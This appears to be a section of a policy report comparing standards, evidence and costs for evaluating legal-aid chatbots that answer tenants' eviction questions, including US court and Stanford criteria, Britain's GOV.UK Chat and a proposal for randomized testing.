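The two American standards for chatbot answers conflict on how specific an answer should be. Souza and Zarnow want general information in short replies, and rule out legal advice. The Stanford criteria favour detailed answers that ask for missing facts, cover exceptions and set out steps the user can take. Souza and Zarnow's approach makes sense for a court, which has to stay neutral between landlord and tenant. A legal aid organisation is on the tenant's side and employs lawyers who may advise her, so the Stanford criteria suit it better.

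The standards also differ on human review. The center's AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts requires a person to check the output and make the final decision in moderate- and high-risk uses. Answering a question about an eviction deadline is surely a high-risk use, so a strict reading would rule out an unsupervised public assistant. But the consortium's guidance is for legal professionals and judges, and the center itself helped fund AVA, which answers the public directly.

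Britain has accepted unreviewed answers for general government information. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a record from the technology department, describes a chatbot that rewrites official guidance and links to the original pages so that users can check its answers. A minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites structured user testing and independent evaluation. In May 2026 the government announced a national release after a pilot, according to MLex's *AI chatbot for UK govt services advice to be rollout nationally* (2026). The Ministry of Justice is more cautious about public tools in its own field. It is developing a chatbot for separated parents who disagree about their children, and tests it with AI-generated personas. Personas allow many tests, but several Stanford teams found that the users they had invented were too generic to stand in for real ones.

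The Legal Services Corporation's standard has the least to do with the content of answers. Its *Summary of Significant Updates* covers security, including plans for responding to incidents, and recommends a policy on how staff use generative AI. An office could meet these requirements and still publish the wrong eviction deadline. But they do address a weakness, since the Stanford teams rated their own tools lowest on upkeep.

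The evidence behind individual requirements is uneven:

| Requirement | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Current, reviewed sources | Beagle+'s test on 42 questions, and known errors from overruled cases |
| Follow-up questions | Attorneys' reviews of 40 chatbot conversations |
| A person who checks answers | Trials with advisers and caseworkers, though health workers accepted most wrong answers |
| Testing by frontline staff | Faults found by one Stanford team |
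| Separate results for each group | Large gaps between groups in some court datasets |
| Warnings to consult a lawyer | Mainly professional opinion |
| Conditions for withdrawal | New York City's experience |

Warnings have the weakest support, although lawyers and regulators routinely call them essential. Telling a tenant to consult a lawyer does little to help if a legal aid office has just turned her away.

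### Cost and the general chatbots

Lawyers' time is the main expense. If two lawyers each spend ten minutes on each of the 870 answers in the comparison of English and Spanish, grading takes 290 hours, or about two months of one person's work. In the Stanford course, several teams had to wait for legal experts to review their tests, which limited their progress more than programming did. Hagan and Al Haider are creating a public collection of test questions and grading rules to reduce duplicated work. A Colorado group could reuse the questions, but its own lawyers would have to supply the answers under Colorado law.

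Reformers can object that tenants will not wait. The National Center for State Courts' *AI tools, self-represented litigants & the future of access to justice* acknowledges that many people without lawyers already rely on general chatbots. Thomson Reuters Institute's *When courts meet GenAI* (2026) reports that the center's consortium had trouble writing advice for them because it was hard to give examples without seeming to endorse a tool. The group instead wrote guidance for clerks, librarians and self-help staff, which helps people who visit a courthouse but not tenants who use a chatbot on their own.

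The objection that delay can harm tenants is correct. Suppose the organisation turns away 3,000 tenants a year and the assistant would cut their default rate by five percentage points. A six-month delay would mean 75 more default judgments. But if the assistant raised the default rate by five points, releasing it six months early would cause the same number. Nobody can know which is closer to the truth without testing. Offering the assistant to a random half of the tenants would let the organisation test it and, if it works, help some of them immediately.

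Some checks would barely delay the release. A lawyer can confirm the deadline rules and remove outdated pages in a few days. The organisation can also put its 300 questions to the leading general chatbots, which are still untested, and publish the results. If one of them makes fewer serious errors than the organisation's own assistant, the organisation should shelve the assistant. It could instead publish a short page of current Colorado eviction rules for tenants to paste into the chatbot they already use.
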